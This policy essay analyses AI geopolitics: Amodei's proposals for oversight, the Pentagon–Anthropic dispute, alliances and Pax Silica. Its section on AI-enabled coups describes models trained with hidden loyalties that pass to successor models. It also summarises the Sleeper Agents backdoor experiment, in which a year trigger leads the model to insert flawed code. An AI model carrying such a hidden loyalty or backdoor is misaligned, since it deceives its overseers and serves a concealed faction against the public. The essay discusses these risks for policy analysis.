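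Karpf had already explained in September why outside monitors need government backing. Amodei compares the evaluators he wants inside AI companies to bank supervisors, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires them. Without enforcement, Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. He adds that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers they work beside will eventually apply for engineering jobs.

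The accord is at least quick. Its first deadlines fell three months after the signing, while Congress can take years to pass a law. It may also establish practices that a later law could enforce. But it would not help much with an agreement between states, because Beijing would have to trust the companies as well as Washington.

In June Amodei proposed a binding system based on aviation safety. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. To keep officials from abusing this power, the law would limit it to those four risks and include protections against political favouritism. Such a system would let a president promise that no American company would release a model that failed the tests. It would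 do less to limit models that a company kept for its own research, unless the law covered those too.

### Public consent to building

A lead in compute requires a lot of construction, and many voters object to it. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centres, and the industry lost nearly all of these votes. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

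These votes don't represent national opinion, since such measures tend to appear where people have already organised against a project. A company that loses in one town can also try another, but moving takes time. On the earlier assumptions, America's five-to-one advantage in computing power gave it a lead of about 13 months. If American construction slipped by six months while China's computing power kept growing at the same pace, America would lose nearly half of that lead.

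Companies could build abroad instead, but some of the easiest places to build are not democracies. In January Amodei warned that less democratic countries with large data centres, often built by companies from democracies, could seize them and run frontier AI for their own purposes. Voters who keep data centres out of Ohio or Virginia might end up strengthening an authoritarian government elsewhere.

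Amodei thinks AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices, as Anthropic has pledged to do. He also thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic fears about AI. If he is right, covering those increases will not win many people over, because they will still worry about their jobs. The complaints in November were more concrete, though, and a town short of water may refuse a data centre however its residents feel about AI. China's government can build more easily because it doesn't have to win such votes, but its citizens also have less chance to refuse the surveillance those data centres could support.

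### Amodei's rule for democracies

Amodei wants democracies to use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He would allow autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, but only under close scrutiny.

Existing law leaves gaps in protection against surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches, but Amodei thinks the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating it. Until recently, nobody could have listened to so many recordings. On the assumptions used earlier for China, a small model could process everything that 340 million Americans say and write with about 12,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The largest AI companies have far more chips than that at a single site, so cost would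 not prevent such surveillance.

His June essay suggests four safeguards. The last column lists objections a government might raise and problems a determined leader might create.

| Safeguard | Abuse it addresses | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make autonomous weapons answer to courts, legislatures and senior officers, perhaps through an off switch | A drone army that obeys illegal orders | An enemy might find a way to use the switch |
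| Ban fully autonomous weapons at home, including in policing | Attacks on citizens | A leader attempting a coup would ignore the ban unless the weapons also refused |
| Stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk | Surveillance that avoids the need for a warrant | Agencies would lose a source they use against criminals and spies |
| Give people facing government action AI as capable as the government's | Unequal legal contests | People cannot use this right against an investigation they don't know about |

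The rule is clearest about surveillance and propaganda. It is less helpful with weapons, because a drone force large enough to deter China could also overwhelm any city at home. A government trying to keep a lead would also want more secrecy and closer ties with AI companies, but both would make a democracy more like China.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Amodei's company, Anthropic, tested the rule in 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. When months of negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. In a post that Built In quotes, he also announced that no military contractor could do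 business with Anthropic.

Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She also blocked Hegseth's order to contractors and Trump's government-wide ban on the company. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

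On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation and cause it to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In late November the Pentagon could still keep Anthropic out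 of military contracts.

Both the Pentagon and Anthropic had a reasonable principle. Voters elect the government, not Anthropic, to decide how to defend the country. But a government that can ruin a supplier for refusing to help with surveillance has removed one of the checks that distinguish it from China's. Limits in a contract are also a weak safeguard, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that accepts its terms. If Congress put the same limits into law, they would bind every supplier, and voters could remove the legislators who set them.

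The dispute also weakened American deterrence, at least for a while. The Pentagon gave up some of the world's best models, while Anthropic insisted that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A foreign government could reasonably have wondered how much of America's lead in AI the American military could use.

### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research nonprofit, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy. They describe three dangers. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve his own interests, and that model could pass the hidden loyalty on to the successors it helped build. Or a few people could keep the most capable models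 to themselves and use them to plan a takeover with capabilities nobody else could match.

Amodei's point about human enforcers can also apply to democracies. If an illegal order needs 100 people to carry it out, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, there is a 99% chance that at least one refuses. If AI reduces the number to five people, the chance falls to 23%. One refusal may not stop a coup, but it can warn others, and plotters who expect refusals may not attempt it.

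*Democracy and Development* (2000), by Adam Przeworski and colleagues, found that no democracy with an income per head above Argentina's in 1975 fell between 1950 and 1990. But if rich democracies survived partly because their soldiers and officials would not cooperate with a coup, that record is weaker evidence that democracy will survive under governments that no longer need those people.

One experiment shows that a developer could give an AI model a hidden loyalty that ordinary safety training would not remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it deliberately, however, and inserting faulty code is far simpler than helping with a coup.

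Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and to let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the most powerful systems. These measures matter for deterrence because if a coalition of democracies won a decisive strategic advantage, people would have a strong incentive to seize control of its leading member. A successful coup there would put that advantage in authoritarian hands, which is the outcome deterrence was meant to prevent.

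### Are open societies at a disadvantage?

In *Why China Will Rule AI*, Nathan Gardels (2026), the editor of the magazine *Noema*, argues that China is better placed to control AI than open societies, which have no institution that can impose control on dangerous models. Scientists and the pope issue warnings, legislators are slow, and people suspect that companies asking for regulation want to shut out competitors. The best he can hope for is that the companies will pause by themselves. In China, by contrast, the Communist Party can act without first building a consensus.

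The Accord supports his description of Washington. But much of America's weakness is a choice, since the same administration used existing law to restrict remote use of chips. The Party's authority also doesn't guarantee that it will control the dangers other countries fear. The list of AI threats that Gardels reproduces from Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, begins with hostile forces using AI to spread political rumours. The Party could presumably have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3, a model with weak safeguards against use in cyberattacks, but did not.

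Openness has also helped the United States attract researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China, but 28% worked there and 42% worked in the United States. Among those working in the United States, slightly more had taken their first degree in China than in America. Allies also find it easier to trust an open country with their data and defence.

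This advantage is shrinking. In 2019 the United States employed 59% of the top group and China 11%. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025) found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers they traced had never left China to study or work. Immigration policy can speed up the decline. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas. Gardels makes a strong case that open societies are slower to impose rules, but the evidence on talent suggests that they would lose much of their lead if they became less open in order to impose rules faster.

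### Where the requirements conflict

Security against spies can make recruitment harder. A company that excluded everyone with Chinese connections would reduce the risk of theft, but it would lose some of its best researchers, who might then work for its rivals.

Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. A government would want very few people to know what its best models can do, while Davidson and colleagues want several bodies to have access so that no small group can misuse them. American surveillance shows how difficult it is to combine secrecy with oversight. A secret court reviews requests to spy on suspected foreign agents inside the United States. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. The court's presiding judge said in 2013 that it had required substantial changes to about a quarter of recent requests, so it was stricter than the totals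 suggest. But the court had also allowed the government to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned of this from a leak, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the collection.

Government control of AI companies creates a similar difficulty. Without it, a president cannot promise restraint or be sure of having the best models in a war. But if one office controlled every frontier model, no company could check its power as Anthropic tried to. Amodei concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control. He proposes letting the government block dangerous models for a short list of reasons, based on outside evidence. This is more limited than nationalisation and would leave several companies competing.

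Oversight also takes time. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, and the appeals court took until September to decide whether he had acted lawfully. That delay was about as long as the American lead over China in AI. A government that must wait for a court before stopping a dangerous model might act too late, but without court review it could stop a model because it disliked the company.

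Congress could reduce this conflict by letting an agency block a release immediately but requiring a judge to approve the order within, say, 30 days. A mistaken order would then delay the release by at most a month. This would not work for sabotage of a foreign AI project, because a judge could not reverse the damage or call off any retaliation. Legislators would instead have to agree in advance on what evidence a president needs to order sabotage and who else must see it.

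## How blocs and alliances could change

The United States needs other countries' help to keep advanced chips from China. The machines that print the chips come from the Netherlands, most of the chips come from Taiwan, and most of the fast memory attached to them comes from South Korea. Any coalition of democracies would need these countries to cooperate for years, and the fact that they are also democracies does not guarantee that they will.

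Democracies have often been on different sides. For much of the Cold War the United States defended dictatorships in South Korea and Taiwan, while India, the largest democracy, bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union. Democracies also disagree about AI. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) contrasts the American approach, which companies and investors lead, with the European Union's, which emphasises regulating risk and protecting fundamental rights.

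### What allies fear

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt asked how states respond to a threatening power. They can balance (join others against it) or bandwagon (side with it in the hope that it will spare them or share its gains). Walt studied 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found far more balancing than bandwagoning. He argued that states balance against threats, and that a strong state is more threatening if it is close, has forces suited to attack and seems to have aggressive intentions. This explains why Western Europe sided with the United States after 1945 against the weaker but much closer Soviet Union.

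Walt expected bandwagoning mainly from weak states with no useful allies. AI could put more countries in that position. If only the United States and China can build frontier models, a country that fears one of them has only the other to turn to.

Glenn Snyder's 1984 article *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* describes two fears that allies face. An ally may fear abandonment, where its partner doesn't help when needed, or entrapment, where its partner drags it into a conflict over interests it doesn't share. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other. If a country joins every American embargo, the United States has more reason to stand by it, but China also has more reason to punish it.

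A protector can now abandon an ally by cutting off its access to an AI model overnight, as well as by withholding troops. In 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues, 2026), the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and Fable. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users, including the partner governments, until the US government lifted the controls.

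Entrapment, in which a country is drawn into an ally's dispute, has a longer history. In 2017 China punished South Korea for hosting an American missile-defence system, and the Korean retailer Lotte, which had provided the land, closed most of its Chinese stores. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, after American officials raised concerns about its Chinese chief executive. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, carmakers ran short, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention within two months.

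### Leverage in the chip supply chain

| Country | What it supplies | Where it is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML sells | China provided about 36% of ASML's sales in 2024, and the machines contain American parts |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China and need American permission to equip them |
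| Japan | Chipmaking tools, silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals | It uses American AI chips and imports rare earths from China |
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced chips | China claims the island, which depends on American weapons |

Each of these countries could slow down American AI, but the United States could also hurt them. Brookings notes that American export rules cover some equipment made abroad with American technology. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and the United States could restrict its access to them.

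Allies' restrictions on chip supplies would take longer to have an effect than American restrictions on access to AI models. Suppose America's computing power would otherwise triple every year, and its allies cut off all supplies needed to make new chips. Even without stockpiles, after one month the United States would still have 91% of the computing power it had expected to have by then, and after six months it would have 58%. An ally that lost access to a model would be affected the same day. Allies' leverage is therefore better suited to long negotiations than to a crisis.

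An ally that imposed an embargo on the United States would also hurt its own companies and help China catch up. Allies would do better to demand guaranteed access to frontier models before they agree to new controls. ASML's machines need regular servicing and spare parts, so the Netherlands keeps some influence over them after they are sold. Taiwan's leverage is less lasting because the United States needs it less as more advanced chip production moves to America.

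Allies would also bargain better together. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe controls a bottleneck in chipmaking through ASML but weakens its position by lacking a coherent semiconductor policy. If the Dutch threatened to withhold ASML's machines while Germany and France negotiated separate deals for access to AI models, Washington could wait for the Dutch to give in.

### Would a decisive American lead reassure allies?

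Around 2020, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed officials from more than a dozen American allies and partners, and 80% said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. By September 2026, Brookings was describing rapidly growing suspicions about American trustworthiness. AI is only part of the reason. In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, for opposing his plan to acquire Greenland, though he soon dropped the threat.

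Walt's theory suggests that allies would react differently to the same American lead in AI. Japan and Taiwan are close to China, so an American lead might be their best protection. Denmark is far from China and has recently had more reason to worry about American intentions.

Allies might want the United States to stay ahead of China, but not so far ahead that it can ignore them. Forethought advises middle powers, countries with some weight in AI but far less than the two leaders, to exploit the United States' need for their help in beating China. It adds that making sure they are rewarded with continued access to frontier AI would be hard. If the United States won decisively, it would no longer need their help, and Forethought imagines it producing 99% of the world's output.

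An ally can distrust the United States a good deal and still prefer that it get far ahead of China. Suppose the ally sees a 20% chance that China will dominate it if the two superpowers stay level, and a 2% chance if the United States gets far ahead. If the ally considers American domination as bad as Chinese domination, it should welcome the American lead only if it thinks the chance of American domination is below 18%. If it considers American domination half as bad, the limit rises to 36%.

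A decisive lead would probably also make Washington less willing to share AI. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a government that considers AI a decisive military resource will also guard it from third parties, who could leak it to the enemy. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect the tightest restrictions if AI advances quickly and the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives is large. They think allies would then need to control a part of the supply chain that Washington cannot easily replace. Amodei's coalition would face this problem if its plan succeeded, because its leading member would have the most reason to withhold AI when AI was most valuable.

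### A coalition led by the United States

The closest match to Amodei's coalition is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains for AI. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, though other counts differ by one. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature in June, after France initially opposed joining.

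Pax Silica is not an alliance of democracies. In November a smaller group of ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten, which include the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, both monarchies without competitive national elections. The EU did not sign, nor did the Netherlands, home to the only seller of the most advanced lithography machines, or Taiwan, the main producer of advanced chips.

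The initiative is also much less ambitious than Amodei's plan. The November declaration set up five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the whole initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. The initiative's stated aims concern supply chains and do not include defending members or rejecting AI-powered repression.

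The State Department said in March that it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. By comparison, five American technology companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings, or about $250 million every three hours. A separate project of up to $50 million would verify cargo in Panama, which might make chip smuggling harder.

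Pax Silica is partly meant to sell American technology. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that its founding declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once, and describes the coalition as the front end of an effort to promote American AI products. This may strengthen the coalition by giving members jobs and investment, but it also makes them more dependent on the United States. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have already protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

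If members did agree on binding controls, a US-led coalition would be the best structure for denying China the most advanced tools, because China could not buy them elsewhere. But every important supplier would have to maintain the controls. If there are five suppliers, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so for a decade, the chance that all five will is only 59%. Joint sanctions would also hurt China more than American sanctions alone. But a threat to impose them would be believable only if members had agreed how to share the losses, since China could retaliate against the weakest member.

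Beijing already regards the coalition as hostile. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls it "an exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. The coalition has therefore made China more afraid of exclusion before gaining much power to deter it.

### An understanding between Washington and Beijing

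The two superpowers could settle the main questions by themselves, and their allies would learn the terms afterwards. They might agree to limit frontier AI, trade chips for inspections, or promise not to interfere in each other's regions. Allies have worried about such deals before. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in 1973 on preventing nuclear war, some European governments feared that Washington had become less willing to use nuclear weapons in their defence.

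The 2026 summits gave allies some reason to worry again. In Shenzhen, Trump met Xi and Vladimir Putin together for the first time. EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) reports that the three leaders used general language about nuclear risks but agreed on no specific steps. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, according to BigGo Finance. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three meetings with Xi, while Xi had strengthened his international position.

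The United States and China are still a long way from a bargain over AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they had not resolved their disputes over AI chips and export controls. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new American chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to test the relationship.

If Washington relaxed its chip controls as part of a real understanding with China, it would weaken deterrence by denial. But it could strengthen deterrence by punishment, because it could threaten to restore the controls if China broke the agreement. The understanding would also give China less to fear from holding back. The main harm would be to extended deterrence, because an American promise to help defend Taiwan would be harder to believe if Beijing thought Washington valued the agreement more than the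 island.

The superpowers could not ignore their allies completely. An agreement that limited computing power would need reliable records of where new chips went, and Taiwanese factories and Dutch, Japanese and Korean suppliers hold many of the best records. Those countries could ask for a seat on whatever body counted the chips.

### A grouping of middle powers

Countries that trust neither superpower could pool their resources. Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea try a modest version of this, which it calls "modular sovereignty". They would share expensive things such as large training runs, data and computing facilities, while each country controlled how it used them. They would not try to match the United States in every part of AI, and would keep working with American companies, and with Pax Silica where their interests aligned.

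Brookings sees the best opportunity in AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems. American companies are less dominant there than in general-purpose models. China is strong in robotics, but many governments would refuse to put a Chinese controller in a power grid, however low its price. The group would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national programmes can plausibly provide only tens of billions. Governments could reduce the gap by promising to buy the products. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so committing 1% of that would guarantee €20 billion in annual sales.

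European cooperation has a mixed record. Airbus succeeded with binding orders from customers and a company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, a project to build a European cloud network, had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a competitor to the American companies. Brookings wants the AI group to follow Airbus. Members that contribute would get access to shared facilities, and big decisions would require a supermajority vote so that no single country could block them.

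Some approaches are less demanding. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) favours small partnerships between countries with complementary strengths. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with a superpower as possible strategies. A country such as the Netherlands can do all three at once.

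A middle-power group would do little to stop China from building powerful AI. It could make its members harder to coerce, a form of denial, by giving them working systems to fall back on if either superpower cut them off. It could also punish a superpower by closing its public markets to that country's companies. This punishment would take effect slowly, but the threat would be fairly believable because it would not depend on an American president.

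#### Independent threats of intervention

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a 2026 proposal that extends MAIM, would give middle powers a much larger role. An international organisation would concentrate most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. It would restrict access for anyone who crossed agreed capability thresholds, and adjust those thresholds as AI advanced. Member states would keep their own means of stopping a dangerous project, from shared off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases.

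Under the proposal, France, Britain and the EU would start this process if the superpowers will not. They would form a coalition open to anyone and announce in advance what would lead them to intervene. They would keep the thresholds for intervention ambiguous but defensible in public, partly to convince people in reluctant countries that refusing to cooperate would be dangerous.

Several independent decision-makers can make a threat more credible. Suppose five states could each disable a forbidden project, and each had a 30% chance of doing so. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one acted would be 83%. NATO has long made a similar argument about British and French nuclear weapons, because Moscow must consider how more than one government might respond. But having more independent decision-makers also makes a mistaken attack more likely. If each of the five had a 3% chance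 per year of wrongly attacking a harmless project, the chance of at least one such attack would be 14% per year.

The plan's larger difficulty is getting started. On the 2025 figures given earlier, the United States and China had about 90% of the world's AI cluster performance, so a coalition without them would control very little of what it wanted to govern. A British threat to disable an American data centre would also be hard to believe, since Britain's nuclear submarines carry American-built missiles. A Dutch threat to stop servicing chipmaking machines would be safer and more believable, but stopping service would take months to have much effect.

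#### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made a much milder proposal in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a November 2026 statement from his office. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

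The compact's main advantage is that it would reach across the blocs, since the United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20. That breadth is also likely to weaken its terms, because the G20 works by consensus. Trump has already spoken against global AI regulation, and authoritarian members would probably resist any definition of human control that limited what their own police could do. The G20 also cannot enforce its agreements.

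The compact could still reduce the risk of accidental war, as the US–China incident channel is meant to, if governments agreed to report serious incidents quickly and let outsiders check the reports. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, a December report in Business Quarter. This sequence weakens his position somewhat, because Britain would be asking other countries to accept independent checks that it had not yet required at home.

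### States and companies that buy from both sides

China's own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, began in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Beijing presents it as open to everyone and offers poorer countries cheap models and a say in setting standards. Kazakhstan became a founding member three weeks after joining Pax Silica.

Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) describes how Kazakhstan benefits from ties with both the United States and China. It signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build a "data center valley", while Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Both superpowers want its minerals and cheap electricity, but either could demand that it choose between them. Hass (2025) argues that Southeast Asian countries would also face danger, as well as limits, if they were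 seen as aligned exclusively with one power.

The State Department told Fortune that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while they participate substantially in initiatives with a competing vision. Brookings describes a draft letter from the department, reported by Reuters in August, that went further by ruling out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, so the wording could also cover a group of middle powers. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send the letter.

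Demanding exclusive loyalty can backfire. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help finance Egypt's Aswan High Dam, partly because Egypt had bought weapons from the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union financed the dam instead and gained influence in Egypt for more than a decade.

Companies also adopt AI from rival blocs, even in the United States. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the Republican chairs of two House committees had found American startups and large companies adopting Chinese models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs considered this a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

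A company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it even if Beijing objects, whereas Mythos users lost access when Washington ordered it cut off. A Chinese open model is therefore useful insurance for a government that fears the United States will abandon it. The model could contain hidden faults, and its developer could stop publishing improvements. But American officials will struggle to persuade others to avoid Chinese models while American companies use them.

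Hedging weakens denial because it gives China more places to rent computing power and sell its models. It also weakens punishment, since a country under sanctions can trade with states that have not joined them. But China also has less reason to fear isolation, so it may lose less by holding back. Threats from a US-led coalition would be less credible, but China would also be less likely to feel it had to act before the coalition isolated it.

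### Events that would show a shift

At the end of 2026, there was some evidence for all four structures, and individual countries did not fit neatly into one. Britain, for example, signed the San Francisco Declaration in the same month it proposed the Manchester Compact. The table lists events that would show the world moving more clearly toward one of them.

| Structure | Events to look for |
|---|---|
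| US-led coalition | Members adopt binding export controls, promise to help an ally that China punishes, or get guaranteed access to American models |
| US–China understanding | Washington trades chip controls for inspections, or agrees limits on AI without consulting Tokyo, Seoul or Taipei |
| Middle-power grouping | Governments put money into a shared company, place binding orders, or jointly refuse an American demand for exclusivity |
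| Hedging | More countries join both Pax Silica and China's organisation, and allied companies put Chinese models in important systems |

A signature is weak evidence of which side a country supports, since Kazakhstan signed up with both sides within a month. Actions that require a government to give something up are better evidence. If the United States restricts a powerful new model again, it will have to decide whether to exempt its allies. An exemption would give the Netherlands and South Korea a reason to keep enforcing chip controls, while cutting allies off again would give them more reason to build their own models or buy them elsewhere.
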